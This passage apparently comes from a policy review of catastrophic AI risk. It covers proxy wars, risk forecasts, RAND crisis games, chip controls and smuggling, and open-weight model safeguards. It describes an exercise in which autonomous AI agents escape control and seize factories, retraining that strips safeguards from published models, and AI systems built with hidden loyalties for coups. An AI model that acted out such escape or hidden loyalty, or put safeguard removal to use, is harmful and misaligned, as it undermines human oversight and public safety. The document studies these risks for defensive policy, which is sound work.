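Their reading of the history has some weaknesses. They count no escalations to great-power war during the Cold War, but Chinese and American armies fought each other in Korea, so the count depends on whether China was a great power in 1950. Even if the true count is zero, the chance of escalation could still have been as high as about 7 per cent per war, assuming there were 40 independent proxy wars. The researchers also write that India and Pakistan have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. But in the two countries' 1971 war, the Soviet Union backed India, while the United States favoured Pakistan and sent an aircraft carrier to the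 Bay of Bengal.

Smaller wars can also unsettle great powers that are not fighting in them. Military governments in the Sahel expelled French troops and turned to Russia, whose promises to them are untested. In Ukraine, both sides are developing AI as they fight, and one Ukrainian system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. The researchers are almost certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on armoured attacks and may favour defenders.

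First strikes enter the argument mainly here, because each side has a reason not to wait if leaders conclude that AI favours whoever attacks first. Most of the other mechanisms involve allies, accidents and misunderstandings. The paper therefore gives some support to the idea that disorder could spread from weak states to strong ones, but less to the idea that strong states would deliberately attack first.

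The researchers call their hypothesis about loss of control the most speculative and do not give it a formula. They suggest that a government losing a war might deploy AI before testing it properly, give it more authority than in peacetime, and use it in places where nobody could safely reach the equipment to shut it down. But a commander whose life depends on a weapon may insist on one that behaves predictably.

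The paper concludes that people who dismiss smaller wars as a minor source of catastrophic risk should now have to defend that view. It makes a good case for more research, but it does not establish that the risk from these wars is within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power war, because it estimates neither. Several routes that each raise a risk slightly may still raise it very little in total.

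### How uncertainty multiplies

Putting numbers into such a formula makes the uncertainty easier to see. Suppose experts are 90 per cent sure that terrorists will make between 1 and 10 attempts a year, that between 1 and 10 per cent will succeed, and that each successful attempt will kill between 100 and 1,000 people. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 death a year, and multiplying the highest gives 1,000.

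If the three errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, because the three figures are unlikely to all be near the same extreme. If each estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, the 90 per cent range for the result is about 4 to 230 deaths a year. The top of that range is still more than 50 times the bottom. Experts who gave only their central estimate of about 32 deaths would hide nearly all of this uncertainty.

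The errors may not be independent, though. If free AI models turned out to be much more capable than expected, they could raise attempts, success and severity together, and the range would widen again towards 1 to 1,000. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* acknowledges a related risk of double counting, because the spread of AI drives several of the paper's mechanisms.

*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), draws on workshops with more than 300 people and uses a similar formula, in which risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. FAS expects AI to affect all three factors at once. It also finds that people start from incompatible views of AI. Some think it is overhyped, some see it as a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, and others see it as a step towards autonomous systems that nobody can control. Averaging their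 estimates might produce a forecast that none of them expects.

### What forecasters have predicted

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, published one of the few studies to put probabilities on part of this problem. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4 per cent with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models.

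If these yearly risks stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3 per cent at the lowest rate, 14 per cent with the more capable AI, and 4 per cent with both that AI and the safeguards. The forecast with safeguards relies partly on restrictions that users can remove from an open-weight model, so it is a poor guide to a world where anyone can download the best systems. The medians also do not show how much the experts disagreed, because they would be the same whether the most worried experts had answered 5 per cent or 50.

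Most of the experts thought AI would not reach the virology threshold until after 2030. They were badly wrong about the timing: the institute tested this with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in 2025. The yearly risk was not necessarily 1.5 per cent by then, since the experts might have revised their views on learning that the test was easier for AI than they had thought.

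Forecasters made a similar mistake about mathematics, where they underestimated AI. In 2022, the institute asked two groups whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Generalist forecasters gave it about a 2 per cent chance and specialists about 9 per cent, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In the eight-week laboratory trial, however, forecasters overestimated what novices could do with AI, so a forecaster who raised every estimate after the Olympiad would have done even worse on the trial.

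An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would also fall far short of state failure. Covid-19 killed millions without bringing down many governments. To extend the forecast to collapse or war, the institute would have to ask how governments would respond, which is the subject of crisis exercises.

### A cyberattack with no known culprit

RAND has run a series of exercises in which participants play an American president's senior security advisers. Each lasts two hours and has two turns. A facilitator acts as national security adviser, and the participants discuss options that fictional staff have prepared.

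*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times with 50 participants in total. The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, investigators trace the attack to AI agents acting on their own, spreading around the world and taking over factories.

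The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese military action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the culprit was an AI system that nobody controlled, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

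Participants also worried that more attacks were coming, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. This is the clearest sign in the exercise that fear could lead a government to act too early. But preventive action could mean shutting down a power network or bombing an adversary, and Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants favoured military force.

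The groups looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted secure communications, faster ways to trace an attack, and a private channel to China set up before any crisis. Many thought the government currently had no good way to shut down only the affected machines. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, participants disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy machines themselves.

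Real governments may not get an answer within a week, as Australia's experience with the OpenAI agent shows. A longer wait might help by giving people time to calm down, or it might force leaders to retaliate while they are still guessing. The exercise cannot show which is more likely because every group received the answer at the same point.

### Beliefs about AGI and the willingness to act

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a game about a race with China. In the game, American intelligence learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

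Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took riskier options more seriously, including ones that might make a crisis with China less stable. They favoured more aggressive action and were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues found that how much time participants thought they had depended on how they defined AGI, so two advisers could disagree about the urgency of a crisis because they meant different things by the term.

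This fits Burdette and Demelash's account of when a preventive attack is most likely. However, RAND did not assign participants their beliefs. Someone who already distrusted China might have been more inclined both to believe in a lasting advantage and to recommend aggressive action.

Random assignment can deal with that problem. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 2023 crisis games whose organisers varied how much players knew about a rival's military AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. This is some evidence against the fear that a technological gap automatically provokes an attack. But the games covered AI as a military tool, not as a system that might give one country permanent dominance. Players may treat a rival's better targeting software as one more weapon and still panic at the prospect of AGI.

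Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have run since 2019 with players as government leaders and company executives. The academics found support for the worry that competition leads to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. In their games, cutting off chip supplies slowed AI down without stopping it, and made relations between the players less stable. A government that attacked chip factories to end a race might therefore make the race more dangerous. The result partly reflects the rules, though, since the designers had to decide how much a chip shortage would slow each player.

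### Exercises with many dangerous actors

Most of these games concern one rival or one rogue system. RAND's Viral Uplift exercise comes closer to a world in which many groups have dangerous abilities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of the exercise with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several governments and non-state groups then race to obtain similar weapons.

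Participants disagreed about whether AI merely strengthened existing biological threats or changed them completely. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them, and when to threaten or use force. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. This defensive choice is sensible because a government can detect an outbreak without knowing which group caused it. But participants were naming the capability they most wanted, so their answer does not rule out an attack by a government that lacked it.

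European officials have role-played a milder version of the problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had backed an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Such a government shares responsibility for the model that criminals are using against it, and the obvious target for action is its own product.

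NTI (2025), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, brought together leaders from government, industry and universities at the Munich Security Conference. Its scenario depicted devastating effects from the misuse of AI in biology. NTI expects malicious users to need less skill as these tools improve, and concluded from the discussion that practical solutions exist. Such a meeting can help leaders agree on what to prepare for, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real outbreak in their own capitals.

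### Scenarios from Ottawa and Washington

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a workshop run by the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, sets out the five futures for 2030 that the participants considered.

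| State of AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|
| Little better than in 2025, and easier to control | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| More advanced, but below AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions |
| Two or more superintelligences under human control | Very fast, AI-driven war |
| One superintelligence under human control | Worldwide tyranny |
| Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction or disempowerment |

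Misuse by small groups and war between powers appear in different rows, just as RAND separated the Wild Frontier from its war scenario. In Ottawa's version, war becomes the main danger when a few governments or companies have superintelligence, and none of the five futures is mainly about states collapsing because everyone has it. This separation is not evidence that the two dangers are unconnected, because the organisers wrote the scenarios beforehand and chose them to illustrate neglected risks, so the participants never had to consider how one might lead to another.

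The workshop's recommendations include limiting the spread of AI that could help people carry out catastrophic attacks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also want leading powers to consider rules that would keep any sabotage and retaliation predictable and proportionate. Such rules would be harder to agree on if several thousand armed groups had to accept them as well as two governments.

CNAS based its August 2026 study of AGI and competition between the United States and China on what it calls "informed speculation", not on an exercise. It considers how the two countries' choices would change through four phases, in which both pursue AGI, one nears it, one obtains it, and finally both have it. It says these phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive as a single, visible event. A government that planned to attack just before its rival obtained AGI might then fail to recognise the moment, or might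 believe more than once that it had come.

CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends that the government prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Theft is an important alternative to a preventive strike because it would let the United States catch up without destroying anything. But China might struggle to tell theft from sabotage, since either way it would find American hackers inside its most valuable computers.

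### What the exercises leave out

An exercise has to begin after something has gone wrong. In Robot Insurgency, the attack has succeeded before the exercise starts, and a week later in the scenario the agents have spread everywhere. The participants' discussion can show what a government would need in that situation, but not how likely the situation is. RAND presents its games as a way to explore uncertain problems and does not use them to estimate probabilities.

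The organisers also influence the answers. RAND's fictional staff propose courses of action, military options were part of the scenario, and RAND's analysts decide afterwards which parts of the discussion were most important. Two hours is enough for participants to notice that a plan is missing, but rarely enough to find out that such a plan would not work.

Participants know that nobody will die if they choose badly, which could make them bolder or more relaxed than real leaders. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of American war games from the Cold War and found that senior players were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This suggests people do not lose all restraint when the stakes are imaginary. But those players were officials who had spent years thinking about nuclear war, and no one has comparable experience with AGI.

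Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and 17 were current or former officials. RAND chose the analysts for their knowledge of AI and its effects on security, and many of the officials for their work or interest in AI policy. Such people may take a warning about AGI more seriously than a president who hears it for the first time. However, RAND invited officials from the State, Treasury, Commerce and War departments and the intelligence agencies, so the discussions were not limited to technical specialists.

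A larger gap is in the roles. Everyone in Robot Insurgency played an American adviser, and everyone in the European games played a minister in a rich, stable country. The organisers scripted the criminals and rogue agents, so no player had to lead a militia that was running out of money, or decide whether a cartel would gain more by bribing a port official than by disabling the port. The games therefore provide almost no evidence about how armed groups would behave if they had advanced AI.

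They also omit the governments most likely to fail. The president of a fragile state might have no cyber agency to consult and might not trust the army to obey. She could bargain with the rebels, ask a neighbour for troops, or bomb a rebel camp before it obtained better weapons, and each choice could draw in another country. An exercise with officials from such states and former insurgents playing their opponents could examine the link between state failure and first strikes more directly. If the organisers randomly varied how sure each group was about who had attacked it, they could measure whether doubt makes people wait or strike.

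## Policy records: what limits on access and stronger defences have achieved

Policies that governments have tried have results to examine, while officials in a crisis exercise can only describe what they would do. The longest record comes from the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

### The nuclear states that never appeared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks arsenals, counts nine today.

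*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces Kennedy's warning to a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study included a table of how soon various countries could test a bomb and how much they wanted one. McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, and that many others could follow as it became two to five times cheaper. Only two of the eight, China and Israel, had it by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never built any.

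| Country | Years to a first test, as estimated in 1963 | Motivation, as estimated in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built a bomb |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Had a bomb by about 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its programme |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built a bomb |
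| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built a bomb |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Gave up its attempt |

Motivation was a better guide than technical ability. Canada was closer to a nuclear bomb than any other country here except China, but never wanted one. Egypt wanted one but could not build it, and the Soviet Union and China refused to supply one.

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, found the same pessimism in forecasts made throughout the nuclear age, and found that independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. That record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that many groups will soon misuse AI. It is less relevant to whether AI will spread, since anyone can already download models a few months behind the best.

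### Why so few countries built the bomb

One explanation for why so few countries have nuclear weapons is that few wanted them. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1985 that the incentives to build them had been weaker than the agencies feared in the 1960s, and that the costs of a weapons programme had since risen. Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by Times Higher Education, suggested that the small number of nuclear states may be the biggest puzzle of the nuclear age, because researchers had mostly studied the few countries that built weapons.

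The historian Francis Gavin gives more credit to American policy. His *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) describes how the United States used treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive military action to keep both friends and enemies from getting nuclear weapons. China's 1964 nuclear test prompted President Johnson to appoint an expert committee, and Gavin's *Blasts from the Past* says the committee's advice helped lead to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Some leading theorists had thought such efforts were pointless. Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) quotes Kenneth Waltz, who argued that American opposition would not stop a country that felt insecure and believed the bomb would protect it.

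Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a related explanation, that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The two shared the burden of enforcement, and each made sure that the other was not quietly helping its allies get the bomb. Other countries could then give up the bomb with less fear that their neighbours would get it.

In Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, several historians question how consistent these policies were. Hal Brands notes that President Carter's defence secretary was willing to set aside objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme for a time. Leopoldo Nuti argues that wider Cold War aims took priority over nonproliferation when the two conflicted.

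All these explanations predict a small number of nuclear states, so we cannot tell from the number alone which is right. The cases where control failed are more informative. India had a nuclear-armed rival next door, and Pakistan had a strong motive while the United States had other priorities. Control seems to have worked best where demand was weak and the great powers agreed.

### Why software is harder to control

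Even a policy that succeeded with states might not be good enough for armed groups. Of the 18 countries in McNamara's full table that had not yet tested a bomb, three went on to build one. If a policy failed at the same rate with 1,000 armed groups, about 170 would get the capability.

Governments also had several ways to detect a nuclear programme, because it needs rare material and large plants. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because the same system can often do civilian and military work, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.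 This might reassure rival armies, but a militia would have no reason to keep a watermark.

### What chip controls have achieved

The closest equivalent to controlling uranium is controlling the chips that train and run AI. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the requirement and did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers.

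Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain this gap well, though different accounting rules can also produce such gaps.

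Inspections meant to catch AI chip smuggling were weak. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that checks were often left to local salespeople, who had an interest in making the sale. In one American case, prosecutors say smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels from real ones. The Justice Department has brought only about six smuggling cases.

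Legal sales may now be a bigger source of computing power for China than smuggling. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that American companies won approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Reuters dates those approvals to the six months from December 2025. Many were for Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. If the companies delivered all the approved chips, China gained more computing power from six months of approvals than from years of smuggling, on Epoch's median estimate.

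Even so, the controls probably slowed China down. Epoch's figures imply that the whole country had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than the largest American data centre has today. Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls, but they were willing to pay smugglers, which suggests they wanted more than they could get legally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by protecting them from American competition. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but his argument may still prove right over a longer period.

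In mid-November 2026, the United States began requiring overseas data centres that serve customers in China and certain other countries to identify their users. It also required licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, a major Malaysian hub, so the rule could have a large effect there, but it is too new to measure the results.

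Chip controls do little to stop an armed group from running a model. Eight large chips can hold Kimi K3, and hundreds of thousands of chips have already got past the controls, so they are unlikely to stop a group from getting eight. The controls affect armed groups mainly by slowing the Chinese companies whose models those groups might download.

### Rules on releasing models

The last good opportunity to control an open-weight model is just before its developer publishes it. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, but the exemption covers the models that a cartel or militia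 could most easily obtain. The controls are still only a draft, though the licensing rule might later give officials a way to delay a dangerous release.

In June 2026, an American executive order set up voluntary government review of models before release. The review can find problems a developer has missed, but developers can decline it to avoid delay.

Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models keep improving at their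 recent pace, they would match today's best closed models well before those measures applied.

An American approval rule would also not cover most of the strongest open-weight models, because Chinese companies publish them. It could still prevent an American company from releasing a model much more capable than the Chinese ones. A joint rule between the United States and China would do more, but China would have to believe that the United States was not simply trying to weaken Chinese companies.

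*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) proposes stricter conditions as models become more capable, with the weights of some models available only to verified users. At present, each developer sets its own standard. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025 by training them to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

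Comparing each new model with those already available also allows danger to build up in small steps. If a developer may release a model up to 10 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, five releases can raise the danger by 61 per cent even though each passes the test. A fixed limit would avoid this, but somebody would have to set it before knowing how much harm people would actually do with the models.

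### Safeguards that survive alteration

Developers would face an easier choice if users could not undo a published model's safeguards, but early attempts to prevent this did badly. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two methods designed to resist further training and found that fairly small changes in how an attacker retrained the model could defeat them. A safeguard can therefore look strong because its designers tested it against too few kinds of attack.

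A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about dangerous biology from a large collection of text, then trained models on the rest. The models kept their other abilities and resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about dangerous biology. Their resistance was more than ten times that of models with safeguards added after training.

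That is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive publication, but it has limits. The models had 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The retraining also used only about 0.05 per cent as much text as the original training, and a well-funded group could use more. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that a user supplied, for example by connecting the model to a search engine.

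Filtering training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. A model can do most useful work without detailed information about dangerous viruses, but one that can repair software can usually break it too. Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot make models that are already public safer.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, the signatories acknowledged real risks but argued that such models make AI more accessible, let outsiders find and fix flaws, and give defenders tools as good as those of attackers. Anthropic did not sign. Days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at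 least as likely".

The letter's best evidence is that Hugging Face used open models to investigate a break-in after closed models had refused to help. Outside researchers also need access to a model's weights to study how it works, and *Deep Ignorance* published its models' weights so that others could test them. Amodei's side can point out that people quickly publish copies of open models altered to refuse almost nothing. A flaw that outsiders find in an open model is also hard to repair, because the old copies remain in use.

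Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But some of the companies that signed the letter also sell closed models, so self-interest does not fully explain their position.

Developers of closed models could meet some of defenders' needs by giving vetted hospitals, banks and security companies versions that refuse fewer requests. This would work well for large companies that can prove who they are, but less well for volunteers who maintain widely used free software or for small governments that a foreign developer does not trust. A ban on open weights would therefore weaken some defenders, even if it reduced the number of attackers.

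### The danger of concentrating power

The strongest objection to restricting AI is that the people who keep access could use it to dominate everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders have long needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials to seize power, and that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three main dangers. An AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader, developers could hide secret loyalties in systems that other people rely on, and a small group could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as military planning and hacking.

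Strict limits on access make exclusive control more likely. They could also help hide it, because outsiders would know less about what the most capable systems could do. If governments responded to the fear of terrorism by giving one agency or company all the best AI, they might prevent some attacks but also make a coup much easier.

One reply is that governments can share access without publishing weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems, banning the use of AI in coups, and auditing systems for hidden loyalties. For example, a government could give a parliament, a court and an opposition party the same model as the army without also giving it to cartels.

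Open weights may also protect against a coup less well than they seem to. A citizens' group with a copy of a model would still face a government that could run a million copies of it, and perhaps a better model too. But the argument for sharing access through institutions assumes that those institutions work. In a country where the ruler already controls the courts and parliament, an open model on a private computer may be the only capable AI that his opponents can use without his permission.

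The two dangers may require different policies. A coup depends on a large advantage over rivals across many abilities, while a small group could cause a pandemic with adequate skill in one narrow area. Governments could therefore restrict a few dangerous abilities and let general ones spread. Data filtering fits this approach, which is a reason to spend more on it.

### What defenders can do with a few months

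In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, argues that trying to indefinitely prevent AI abilities from spreading will fail because the cost of reproducing them falls so quickly. She proposes that society treat an ability's first appearance in the most advanced models as a warning, and use the time before it becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare.

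*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also favours defence over nonproliferation. They argue that limits on access create a single point of failure, because society has nothing to fall back on once a model leaks. They would put many defences close to where the harm occurs. A request for a model to write a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see that the sender has written to 10,000 strangers and linked to a fake bank website.

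A few months help some defences more than others. AISI calculated that a long attack with a leading closed model costs about $85, so a hospital could test its own network 100 times for $8,500. It would then need staff to repair the flaws the model found. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could look for flaws before similar models became widely available. This is the clearest attempt so far to use a buffer as Toner suggests.

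Other defences take much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, received emergency approval about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. A replacement for a large power transformer can take two years or more to arrive. Governments have to start building such defences before a model shows the dangerous ability, perhaps by stockpiling masks, keeping spare transformers and requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

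Limits on access can give defenders more time. If open models match a new hacking ability after four months, and a hospital needs six months to replace its oldest machines, the hospital is exposed for two months. If chip controls and later releases extend the delay to nine months, the hospital finishes with three months to spare. The debate over restricting access or strengthening defences is therefore partly about how much each extra month would cost and how much it would limit people's freedom.

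The buffer is also much shorter for some defenders than for others. A large American bank may get an unreleased model to test its systems, but a provincial hospital in a poor country may not get a similar model until attackers do. Without outside help, the states most likely to fail would have the least time to prepare.

RAND's recent papers make a strategic case for resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should try to maximise the benefits of AI minus the damage it causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that one country gains 10 a year from AI but loses 4 to accidents and attacks, while another starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 1. The second country's total net benefit matches the first's six years after the first country started, and exceeds it from then on. Jackson writes mainly about AI accidents,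 but the backups and quick repairs that limit damage from accidents would also limit damage from attacks.

Frelinger and Mueller apply similar reasoning to conflict. Their "Rideout" strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare the armed forces to counter new AI weapons quickly, so that a rival would have less to gain from an attack. It does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it. Resilience works against accidents, criminals and states, even if nobody knows which of them caused the damage. Its main weakness is that some losses, such as deaths in a pandemic, are irreversible.

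### Measures against first strikes

A government has less reason to attack early if it can check what its rival is doing. Brundage's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues proposes shared safety and security standards, ways to verify them, and rewards and penalties to make countries comply. He sees common ground between the United States and China on keeping people in control of AI, protecting the most capable models from theft, and preventing AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

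Verification would start with chips, which only a few companies can make and which can do only a limited number of calculations a second. Inspectors could ask a country to explain how it had used most of its computing power, then try to reduce the unexplained remainder, which Brundage calls "dark compute".

That remainder would have to be very small to rule out every dangerous project. Suppose a country had a million chips and inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them. With the other 50,000, the country could train a model like Kimi K2.5, which took about 4 million chip-hours, in a little over three days. A model that needed 86 times as much computation, as xAI's Grok 4 did, would take more than nine months. Inspectors might therefore catch an attempt to build a leading model and still miss a slightly older one. They would also need a reliable starting count, but Epoch's estimates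 of the number of chips smuggled to China differ by as much as 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

Brundage would reward compliance with better access to technology and punish violations with sanctions, remote shutdown of chips and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. He distinguishes that threat from a first strike because it would enforce a known rule instead of acting on a vague fear. The distinction is useful but not fully reassuring, because the United States also justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing violations of UN resolutions, and it was wrong about Iraq's weapons.

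A leading country could also try to convince its rivals that it will not use AI to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. A public promise would do little to reassure rivals if a government could gain far more from world domination than it would lose by breaking the promise, because an aggressive government would make the same promise and wait. A future president also might not share the current one's intentions. More convincing measures would make domination difficult, for instance by changing what AI systems can or will do.

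Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to completely reassure a rival that was certain the United States would get overwhelming power and would want to use it. Real rivals are less certain about both, so even partial reassurance could keep them from attacking. Reassurance would help most if a public promise came with changes that rivals could inspect.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, so setting up a channel before the first serious AI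 crisis is progress.

Whether anyone will answer is less certain. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. There is no public evidence yet that the new AI channel has worked in an emergency.

No armed group takes part in any of these arrangements. The channel could still reduce the danger from such groups, because a government suspected of an attack that criminals carried out could quickly deny responsibility and offer evidence. But neither China nor the United States has agreed to stop its companies from deliberately publishing capable models.

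A wider agreement could make each government responsible for groups on its own territory. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 did this for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by requiring every state to pass and enforce laws to keep them from non-state actors. A similar rule for AI could require governments to monitor large data centres and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Governments that had already lost control of much of their territory would be least able to enforce it, and would need money, equipment and trained inspectors from abroad.
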